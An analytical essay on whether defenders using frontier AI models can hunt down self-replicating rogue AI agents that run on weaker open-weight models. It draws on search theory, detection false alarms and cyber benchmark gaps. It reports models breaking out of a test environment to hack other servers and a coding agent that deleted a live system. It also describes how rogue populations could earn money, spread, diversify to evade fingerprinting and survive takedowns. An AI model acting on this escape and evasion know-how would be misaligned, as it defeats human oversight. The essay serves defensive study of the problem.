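# Do defenders with frontier AI models outclass rogue AI agents running weaker ones?

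## Rogue agents, their pursuers and the claimed advantage

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, reading web pages, writing files and spending money. Engineers call this software a harness, and it gives the model tools, a memory and a way to divide up work. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, lets users plug in models from different companies. Most agents work for somebody who can stop them, but a rogue agent acts outside the control of any developer, owner or operator. An agent can be rogue even if nobody intended harm. For example, a hobbyist might have an agent install itself on a rented server and then forget about it, while the agent goes on earning enough to pay the rent.

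A single such agent is a small problem, because it stops when someone finds its server and switches it off. A rogue population is harder to deal with, because it consists of many copies that keep themselves running and can replace copies that others shut down. An example is a few hundred copies spread over cloud accounts in a dozen countries, where the survivors open a new account whenever a provider closes one. A defender is anyone who finds, blocks or removes rogue agents, including security teams, cloud providers, AI developers and governments. An internet provider that disconnects a customer's infected television box is also a defender, even if it uses no AI.

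A common reason for not worrying much about this contest is that rogue agents would probably have to use older or smaller models, while their pursuers could use the best existing models and far more computing power. This argument is plausible, but it combines several separate claims.

### Four kinds of rogue activity

In 2026, people used the phrase "rogue AI" for events that had little in common. That October, Sourbut (2026) proposed four types in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the barriers of the environment where a developer keeps the agent. In a full escape, the agent would also keep running where its developer could not switch it off. Insider infiltration means that an agent uses a trusted position inside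 an organisation against that organisation. According to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out had both happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, models under test at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment and then into Hugging Face's servers. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* counted this as the only break-out among the cases disclosed by early August, since in the others the testers had connected the models to the internet themselves, by mistake or on purpose. That count may be wrong, because shortly before, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* had described an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet to post its benchmark results,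 which looks like another break-out.

Insider cases may not be far off. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners from security, intelligence and AI safety, and concluded that an agent working inside an institution can drift past its intended limits with existing capabilities. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. This was more an accident than an infiltration, but it points to a difficulty for the optimistic argument, because an agent inside an organisation runs on whatever model the organisation has bought, and the people trying to catch it may have nothing better.

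Nobody appears to have confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world case of lost control, and in November, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) still described AI models that spread by themselves across household devices as a theoretical danger. It is unclear how reassuring this is. The essay *personality self replicators*, which appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in early 2026, argues that the first difficulty would be noticing such agents at all. An agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model.

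### What a population needs in order to last

A population of AI agents outside anyone's control needs a model, machines to run it on and money to pay for them. It also has to avoid being removed and replace the agents it loses.

The model is the bulkiest part of a rogue agent. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and 500 billion of them at two bytes each take up a terabyte. Sending one copy over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. Company networks are faster, but people monitor them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared moving even 100 gigabytes for every newly hacked machine to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain" in remarks to The Guardian quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another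 Machine*.

Machines and money are easier to get, at least in small amounts. Several cloud companies offer free servers that would be enough for a light agent, one that uses a model running on someone else's computers. For income, *personality self replicators* lists gig work, prediction markets, newly issued cryptocurrency tokens, scams and requests for donations. Many of these attempts fail at present, but the essay predicts that more will succeed as models improve, because an agent can work for much less than a human.

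*personality self replicators* describes four main ways defenders can attack a rogue agent. A hosting company can close the server, which works well unless the agent hides its location or runs on a network with no central host. The company that supplies the model can refuse the agent's requests, but the agent may then switch to another supplier. Banks can freeze accounts, though cryptocurrency is harder to stop. Security researchers can also look for a flaw in the harness that would let them disable every agent built on it, but they have to use it before the harness's developers patch it, and such flaws are patched quickly.

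A population of rogue agents grows when its copies start new ones faster than defenders remove them. If each copy starts, on average, *b* new copies a week, and defenders remove a share *d* of all copies in the same week, a population of *N* copies changes by about (*b* − *d*)*N*. If each copy starts one new copy a week, the population grows even when defenders remove 60 per cent of it every week. Ordinary malware can also recover after a takedown. Police from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet network in 2021, and within a year Emotet was spreading again.

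In RepliBench, a test suite that breaks replication into component tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that frontier models were good at obtaining computing power but weaker at copying themselves onto it and keeping access to it. None of the seven models tested could do every part, and AISI warned that success on all the parts would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. These results are now dated, and self-copying experiments in 2026 have gone further.

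### Where the model comes from

A rogue agent can run on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. One example is GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and anyone running a copy can remove its safeguards.

Theft is another way, and it would give the agent a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. The unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack counts as one. The thief could be an outsider, the model itself or an employee. Transformer's article on internal deployments raises the possibility of a malicious insider who hijacks a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government.

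Instead of running its own weights, the agent can also send its requests to a hosted model through a paid or stolen account. This gives it a model as good as any its pursuers can buy. *Personality self replicators* considers this case. OpenClaw agents differ from one another by about 50 kilobytes of text, so the agent can copy itself in about a second without copying the terabyte of model weights.

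A rogue agent that uses a frontier model through a provider depends on a company that can cut it off. Bollinger and colleagues argue that every reasoning step at frontier level has to pass through a small number of cloud providers. They call this the "inference chokepoint" (inference means running a trained model) and consider traffic to those providers the most reliable structural point of detection now available. But agents could spread their requests over several providers, split a suspicious task into innocent-looking pieces, or fall back on an open-weight model. The last option becomes more attractive as open-weight models improve, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see much less of an agent that runs entirely on local machines.

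To operate independently, an agent needs its own copy of a model, which will usually be older or smaller than the frontier models. This is partly because the leading developers mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves, and the models open to download trail them by some months. A stolen copy of a frontier model starts level but falls behind as developers release better ones. Hardware also limits what an agent can run. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it needs expensive data-centre machines, which belong to companies with security staff. Cheap, badly protected devices are plentiful but cannot hold it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's researchers ran a model of 26 billion parameters across fifteen Android television boxes at about $55 each. Together the boxes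 produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, at which rate a thousand-token answer would take 43 minutes.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make some of the stronger model's ability public without the release of its weights. For example, a developer might collect a million answers from a hosted frontier model and train a small open-weight model to imitate them.

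### Four premises

The claim that defenders outclass rogue agents needs all of the following:

1. Defenders have better models.
2. Defenders have more computing power.
3. Defenders can use both on the task in time.
4. The task rewards capability.

Any one of them can fail while the rest hold.

Benchmarks are the main way to check whether defenders have better models. The capability lead is the difference in score on a specified test. If the defenders' model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and the agents' model solves 55, the lead is 25 points. The lag is the same difference expressed in time. If the best model of eight months ago also scored 55, the lag is eight months. Some of the most informative security tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to measure how far an agent gets in a multi-step attack, such as one that starts on an employee's laptop and has to reach the payroll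 database. However, benchmark scores don't show which model each side has. The premise that defenders have better models is wrong if an agent has access to a hosted frontier model, and even further from the truth if the escaped model is newer than any on sale.

Computing power here mainly means run-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. More run-time compute allows longer reasoning, more agents or more attempts, such as trying a problem fifty times and keeping the best answer. Controlled experiments that vary the number of attempts or agents can show how much this helps each side. Rogue agents might seize a great many machines. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, most of them Android television boxes. If all of these matched the boxes in Anthropic's test, they could run about 130,000 copies of the test's small model,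 but each copy would take most of an hour to produce a page of text. Defenders as a group have far more computing power than that, though a single defender, such as a hospital under attack, may have very little.

The deployment delay is the time between a frontier model gaining a capability and that capability protecting real systems. If a model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw in March, and the owners of the affected routers install the repair the following January, the delay is ten months. If the agents' models lag the frontier by eight months, the agents are effectively two months ahead, despite having the worse model. Slow detection and refused access also delay defenders. In the incidents that Transformer reviewed, developers and testers took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour, and in some cases months. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*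 reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model in its response because commercial models would not process genuine attack material. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* reports that OpenAI gave the company access to its models with enhanced cyber abilities only afterwards.

The premise that the task rewards capability gets the least attention and may matter most. In chess the stronger program nearly always beats the weaker one, but in noughts and crosses any competent player can force a draw against even the most intelligent opponent. Formal models of hiding and searching help to show which game the pursuit of rogue agents resembles, and controlled experiments that pit stronger models against weaker ones can test the resemblance. Some parts of the pursuit depend more on authority than on intelligence. An internet provider needed the power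 to disconnect customers, but no frontier model, to quarantine those infected by the Mirai botnet. Within 14 days, 92 per cent of the infections were gone, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

An absolute threshold is a level of capability that is enough to survive or do serious harm, however strong the defenders' models are, just as competent play at noughts and crosses is enough to avoid losing to any opponent. One might lie at the point where a model small enough to run on the television boxes can copy itself. The models that can now carry out the whole copying sequence are too large for such devices, and The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models under 30 billion parameters manage the individual steps but struggle to complete the sequence. Anthropic expects small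 models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It also thinks the resulting population would be hard to stop, because there would be no central point to switch off. A good quarantine could still defeat a small model that can copy itself, so this ability may be enough for spreading but not for surviving. If it is enough for surviving, a larger capability lead for defenders would not by itself remove the population.

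## Models of hiding and searching

Search theory, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with looking for things that are hard to find, partly answers whether greater capability is an advantage in the pursuit of rogue agents. It began in the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to detect hostile submarines. The same mathematics can be applied to an AI agent on a rented server, because it assumes only a searcher who looks repeatedly and a target that any single look may miss.

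### The random-search formula

Suppose a security team is looking for one rogue agent somewhere in a cloud provider's network. Let λ be the search rate, meaning the team's chance of finding the agent per day of looking, given that it has not found it yet. To get the chance of success over *T* days, divide the time into *m* short looks. Each look succeeds with probability λ*T*/*m*, so the agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − λ*T*/*m*)^*m*. As the looks become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−λ*T*), and the chance of detection is

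*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*).

With a search rate of 0.1 per day, the team has a 63 per cent chance of finding the agent within 10 days, 95 per cent within 30 and 99 per cent within 46. *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1975) derives a more general version in which the rate can change from day to day, and λ*T* is replaced by the rate added up over the whole search.

The formula goes back to Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the Navy's group. His paper *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) set out methods for applying probability to detection under different conditions of contact between searcher and target. In the textbook case, a ship moves at random through an area *A* at speed *v* and detects anything within a strip of width *w*. It sweeps an area *wv* every hour, so λ = *wv*/*A*. A stronger model in effect widens the strip, because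 it can recognise an agent from fainter evidence, such as an odd pattern of payments that a weaker model would miss. More computing power raises the speed, because the defender can read more logs in a day. Good information about where agents tend to run shrinks the area.

By the time the ship has swept an area equal to *A*, it has only a 63 per cent chance of having found its target, because its random path keeps crossing itself. A ship that sailed in parallel lanes would have found a stationary target by then. The formula therefore suits a searcher that keeps no record of where it has looked, or a target whose movements make such a record out of date, as an agent's would if it changed servers every few days.

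Searching faster does not help a defender who is looking in the wrong place because, as Forrest points out, the chance of detection on any look is zero if the place examined is empty. If the agent runs on a private network that the defender has no right to inspect, a better model can only rule out other places more quickly. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) deals with a milder form of this problem, in which the searcher's map of likely hiding places is wrong. If the target is stationary and the search plan makes the best use of the map at every moment, the true chance of detection still approaches certainty as the search time grows without limit. This result offers little reassurance to a defender whose targets copy themselves during the search.

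### From one hider to a thousand

Now suppose *n* agents hide independently, so that finding one doesn't help the defender find the others. Each survives with probability exp(−λ*T*), and the expected number of survivors is *n* exp(−λ*T*). If there are 1,000 agents and the search goes on until λ*T* is 4.6, the defender finds 99 per cent of them and about ten survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

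The probability of finding all *n* agents within time *T* is (1 − exp(−λ*T*))^*n*. For 1,000 agents, this reaches 95 per cent when λ*T* is about 9.9. At a search rate of 0.1 per day, the defender would need 46 days to find the first 990 agents and another 53 days for a 95 per cent chance of having found the last ten.

This burden grows slowly with the number of agents, which is encouraging for a defender with a capability lead. The λ*T* needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding every agent is roughly the natural logarithm of *n*, plus 3. It is 3.0 for a single agent, 9.9 for a thousand and 16.8 for a million. Growth from 1,000 agents to a million therefore raises the required λ*T* by only 70 per cent, and a defender whose model raised λ by 70 per cent would need no extra time.

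However, this calculation leaves out the work of removing agents. One pass through a provider's logs might reveal ten agents or ten thousand, but somebody still has to investigate each one and close its account, so the work of removal grows in proportion to *n*.

The calculation also uses the same search rate for every agent, as if all were equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 990 of the thousand have a search rate of 0.1 per day and the other ten have a rate of 0.001, perhaps because they run where few people look. After 99 days, the defender would expect to have found about 99% of all the agents, but only one of the ten that are hard to find.

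A few survivors matter more if they can copy themselves. If the hunt stops, ten agents that double every week will number 1,000 again in less than seven weeks. While the hunt continues, defenders still have to remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves, so λ must be larger than *b*, the number of new copies that each agent starts, now counted per day.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) gives a simple picture of what drives replacement. If a processor costs a dollar an hour to rent, an agent that can steadily earn that much without help can keep running, and any surplus pays for more copies. Segerie expected the number of agents to level off eventually, leaving a population that, like an endemic virus, is hard to shut down. In the terms used here, the number would level off when machines or income became scarce enough for *b*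 to fall to λ. A better searcher would lower that level, but it would eliminate the population only if λ exceeded *b* even when agents were few and opportunities plentiful.

### Copies with the same habits

Copies of one model in the same harness are likely to choose similar names, phrase messages in similar ways and make the same mistakes, so a defender who catches one can study it and look for the rest. Bollinger and colleagues list this among their detectable traces as statistical fingerprinting, which compares features such as preferred domain names, quirks of language and default cloud providers. They rate its feasibility and value as medium. A flaw in the shared harness could also help a defender who has captured one copy to capture many others.

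In the extreme case, catching one agent immediately exposes its whole family, meaning every agent with the same habits. A family of *s* agents then has a search rate of *s*λ, because the defender needs to find only one of them. The table below divides 1,000 agents, each with an individual search rate of 0.1 per day, into more and more families.

| Number of families | Agents in each | Time for a 95 per cent chance of exposing all 1,000 |
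|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 13 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99 days |

Real defenders would be slower, because they need time to work out a fingerprint and send it to other companies, which then have to act on it, but the proportions are still informative. Identical copies make each other easier to find, so a large uniform population is in more danger than a small one. Splitting one family of 1,000 agents into 1,000 separate families makes the search about 3,300 times as long, whereas increasing the number of independent agents from 1,000 to a million makes it only 1.7 times as long.

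A capability lead probably helps defenders most here. A stronger model might notice what apparently unrelated families have in common, such as the way the underlying model plans a task or recovers from an error. A weaker agent might be bad at changing its own habits, or might not know what they are. Experiments are needed to find out how different the copies of one model can become, and the results would shift the estimate by more than most plausible changes in λ.

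Hunting rogue agents can also make their population more diverse. Defenders remove the agents that are easiest to recognise, while the others keep copying themselves. If the copies inherit the traits that make these agents unusual, the average survivor becomes harder to find. This may not continue indefinitely, because many variants would work worse than the originals and die out even if defenders did nothing.

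### False alarms

These models assume that the defender never mistakes anything else for a rogue agent. Forrest observes that search theory often ignores false alarms, in effect treating the time spent on them as small compared with the search itself. That is doubtful for rogue agents, because they would be rare among a huge number of ordinary accounts. Many of those accounts now belong to legitimate agents that also work all night and send requests to language models.

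To take false alarms into account, a defender needs three probabilities. The detection probability, *P*d, is the chance that a test flags an account that really is rogue. The false-alarm probability, *P*f, is the chance that it flags an innocent one. The prior probability, *P*, is the share of accounts that are rogue before anyone runs the test. The share of flagged accounts that are really rogue, known as the precision, is then

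*P* × *P*d / (*P* × *P*d + (1 − *P*) × *P*f).

Suppose 10,000 accounts out of 100 million are rogue, and a test detects 99 per cent of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. It flags 9,900 rogue accounts and 99,990 innocent ones, so about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts are rogue. At 20 minutes per account, checking them all would take one analyst about 18 years of full-time work.

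A strong model could do much of that checking. If it applied a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent, 9,801 rogue accounts and about 100 innocent ones would remain flagged, a precision of 99 per cent. Defenders' extra computing power helps here, because they may be able to run long investigations of 110,000 accounts, though doing so for 100 million would be far too expensive. But the second test needs different evidence. If both tests rely on activity at all hours, they will both wrongly flag the same automated web shop.

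As the defender removes rogue accounts, false alarms make up a larger share of the accounts it flags. Once it has removed 9,900 rogue accounts, only 100 are left. Even if another round of testing caught 99 of those, it would also flag about 100,000 innocent accounts, or about a thousand for every rogue one. For half of the flagged accounts to be rogue, the false-alarm probability would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The last rogue accounts therefore take more work to remove, both because they take longer to find and because the defender has to sort through far more false alarms for each one.

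An operator can catch more rogue agents by lowering a detector's alarm threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm. A better model can improve the whole curve, so that the defender catches more agents at the same false-alarm rate, but it cannot extract information that the data do not contain. If the logs record only how much traffic each account sends, and rogue and innocent accounts send the same amount, no model can do better than chance at telling them apart.

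A better model also can't settle how many innocent customers it is acceptable to cut off. One of the rules that Forrest describes, the Bayes criterion, sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example above, suppose that closing an innocent account is just as bad as missing a rogue one. The provider should then act only on evidence that a rogue account is at least 9,999 times as likely to produce as an innocent one. A rogue account is only 990 times as likely to be flagged by the test, so a flag isn't enough. If missing a rogue agent is 100 times as bad as closing an innocent account, the threshold drops to about 100, and the provider should close every flagged account straight away, including nearly 100,000 that belong to innocent people. Someone with the authority to cut off innocent customers has to choose between these policies.

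### Looking for traces in public

Bollinger and colleagues propose starting with open-source intelligence, the systematic use of publicly available information such as domain records, public code and conversations users have posted online. They identify 12 kinds of trace and rate each for feasibility and value. They rate two highly on both. The first is transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour. The second is output far more thorough than a task requires, or too sophisticated for its apparent purpose, as when an agent uses the methods of a state intelligence service for something trivial. They give non-stop activity at an inhuman pace a low value rating because it is easy to imitate.

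These ratings apply better to an agent inside an institution, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the nearer-term priority, than to an independent population. A transcript exists only if somebody was talking to the agent, and a rogue agent that works for nobody may have no users to report it. The most direct sign of a rogue population would be unexplained copying across machines. The proposal rates the feasibility of detecting this as low with public information but high with regulatory access to companies' records. That improvement in the search rate would come from legal powers, so a defender with a mediocre model and access to the records might do better than one with an excellent model and no access.

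Bollinger and colleagues say that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has validated their methods on real incidents. So nobody yet has a trustworthy detection probability to use in the formula for precision. But researchers could already estimate the false-alarm probability by running the same checks on ordinary activity and counting how many innocent accounts they flag. That estimate would be worth having before an emergency, because precision depends heavily on the false-alarm probability when rogue agents are rare.

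### Could a determined hunt finish the job?

In the AI Alignment Forum discussion that followed Segerie's post, one participant made a strong argument that weaker agents, of roughly human ability, might be difficult to shut down completely even if the world made a concerted effort. They could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough skilled labour to develop its own security practices. The participant compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived very expensive attempts to eliminate them. However, the participant thought that defenders could keep such agents away from most of the world's AI processors, and did not think that survival alone would enable the agents to take over or do serious damage.

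A hundred truly separate cells of ten agents would correspond to the third row of the table above. But the comparison with insurgents may be too favorable to the agents. Human cells are made up of people with different backgrounds, while cells that run on the same weights start with the same habits. Each cell would have to depart from those habits in its own way. If the cells only seem different, the population is closer to the first row.

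One participant in the discussion replied that the more labour the agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. This is right if the agents share habits, because the defender then needs to capture only one, and more agents give it more chances to do so. If the agents work in independent cells, adding more leads to more captures but also more survivors. The same participant said that crime is hard to prevent, but that it is relatively easy to stop criminals from buying computing power with the proceeds. Others doubted that anyone could control the sale and rental of processors closely enough to do this.

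Another objection was that rogue agents would have so much less computing power than AI companies that they would soon fall behind, unless the world deliberately slowed AI development. And governments that could coordinate a slowdown could probably also restrict rogue agents severely. The reply was that fully cutting the agents off might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. It might even require measures that responsible organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents to seize, illegally if necessary, the resources that rogue agents would otherwise use.

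Both sides accept that defenders could limit the number of rogue agents. Whether those that remain matter depends partly on how much harm a small group can do, which no model of searching can estimate.

### RAND's options against a global rogue AI

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has published work on something close to that last idea. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI that is spreading or has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Such an AI is much more dangerous than a few hundred agents that pay for their own servers. The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, so it leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

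The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Defenders would not have to find the rogue agents first, because the pulse would hit every machine in the area, whether or not it was running one. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and roughly 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the machines inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

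Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate. One way is to attack the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine are based in the United States. However, many other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and software that already has the numerical addresses does not need the names. Disabling the routing system would require control of most of the world's largest network providers. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. It would reduce *b* in the search model without raising λ, and defenders would have to keep searching without the internet.

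Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. He describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. He also describes a hunter/killer AI that would spread from machine to machine, find the rogue AI and remove it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered, defended devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be decisive if capability depends on available computing power. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

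This is the simplest form of the optimistic argument, and Vermeer mainly doubts whether the hunter could be both effective and controllable. It may be too slow if it has to wait for human approval, but it may become a second rogue AI if it can act freely on other people's computers. The hunter's computing advantage might make up for the restrictions on it, but nobody has tested this.

False alarms would make the hunter dangerous even if it stayed under control. If it inspected 100 million innocent devices with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would attack legitimate software on 100,000 of them. Many of those devices would be in other countries, whose governments might not believe that the attack was a mistake. In RAND's 2025 exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that working out who was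 responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. A foreign government attacked by an American hunter would also need to identify the attacker, and it might have only a few hours to decide whether it faced a rogue AI, a defensive tool or an act of war.

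## Measured distance between closed and open-weight models

The search models show how a better searcher would help, but not how much better the defenders' models are. Researchers can't measure that directly because they have no rogue population to test, so they compare open-weight models, which an independent rogue agent could run, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of their estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the closed frontier. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs between tasks and partly because researchers count the months differently.

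### A general index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it measured how long open-weight models had taken to match the scores closed models had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's headline figure was three months. Closed models led by an average of 7 points on the index, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which they did with DeepSeek-V2, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

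In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap again with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and closed models led by 8 points.

These two numbers are somewhat inconsistent. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points should take 6.9 months, and even at 15 points a year it would take 6.4 months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

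Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). It treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of the resamples.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 the previous August, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in November, five months before Kimi K2.6 was released. But the confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost completely, so under Epoch's rule the two may well count as level, and the lag would then be measured from November instead of August.

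Epoch calculates that the average lag would be six months if an open-weight model had to have the higher best estimate to count as caught up. The small remaining difference is unsurprising, because the frontier advances in jumps and a straight-line conversion is only approximate. Epoch can statistically demonstrate a lag of roughly four months, but six is a better guess at the actual lag and so seems more useful for judging a contest between defenders and rogue agents.

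### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these lags are measured backward from the best open-weight model of the day. A defender would rather know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. In September, when that figure would have been most useful to a defender, it could only be forecast.

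The two lags can differ a lot after a sudden advance. If a closed developer makes a large jump this month, the backward-looking lag barely changes, because it compares open-weight models with an older frontier. But open-weight developers might need a year to make the same jump.

A backward-looking lag also depends on the day it is measured. If a new open-weight model comes out every three months and is always four months behind at release, the lag grows to seven months just before the next release and averages five and a half. An estimate that compares release dates gives the lowest value in this cycle, whereas Epoch's May 2026 estimate averages the lag over every day.

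A model's weights may also come out later than the model itself. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A rogue agent that needs its own copy has to wait for the weights, which can lengthen a lag measured from the release date by up to two weeks.

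### Hacking tests

General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which AISI has tracked since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a badly designed cipher. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February.

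The other kind of test was a cyber range. AISI's main example is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

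AISI combined these results to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the cyber ranges less weight because it had far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

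AISI warned that its result does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever observed. The next open-weight models gave some idea of how long catching up might take.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, whereas the best closed models had completed it in six or seven.

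The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for each stage from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. A difference in overall score can understate the practical lead, because an attacker who needs to take over the machine gains little from completing only the earlier stages.

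### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers ran it on ExploitBench and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. Mythos Preview produced 56, or 14 per cent. Kimi K3 had produced none in 41 attempts a few weeks earlier; at GLM-5.3's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about five. Different testers ran the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 experiments, so differences in set-up may explain some of the improvement.

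On this benchmark, an open-weight model took about four months to match April's jump, which is one of the few forward-looking lags available. But Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with the newer Claude Mythos 5, a comparison nobody had independently verified. The two were nearly level on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a separate timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

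These figures are believable, even though a developer has reason to flatter its own model, because they show GLM-5.3 clearly behind on exploitation. Its 54.4 per cent is also close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

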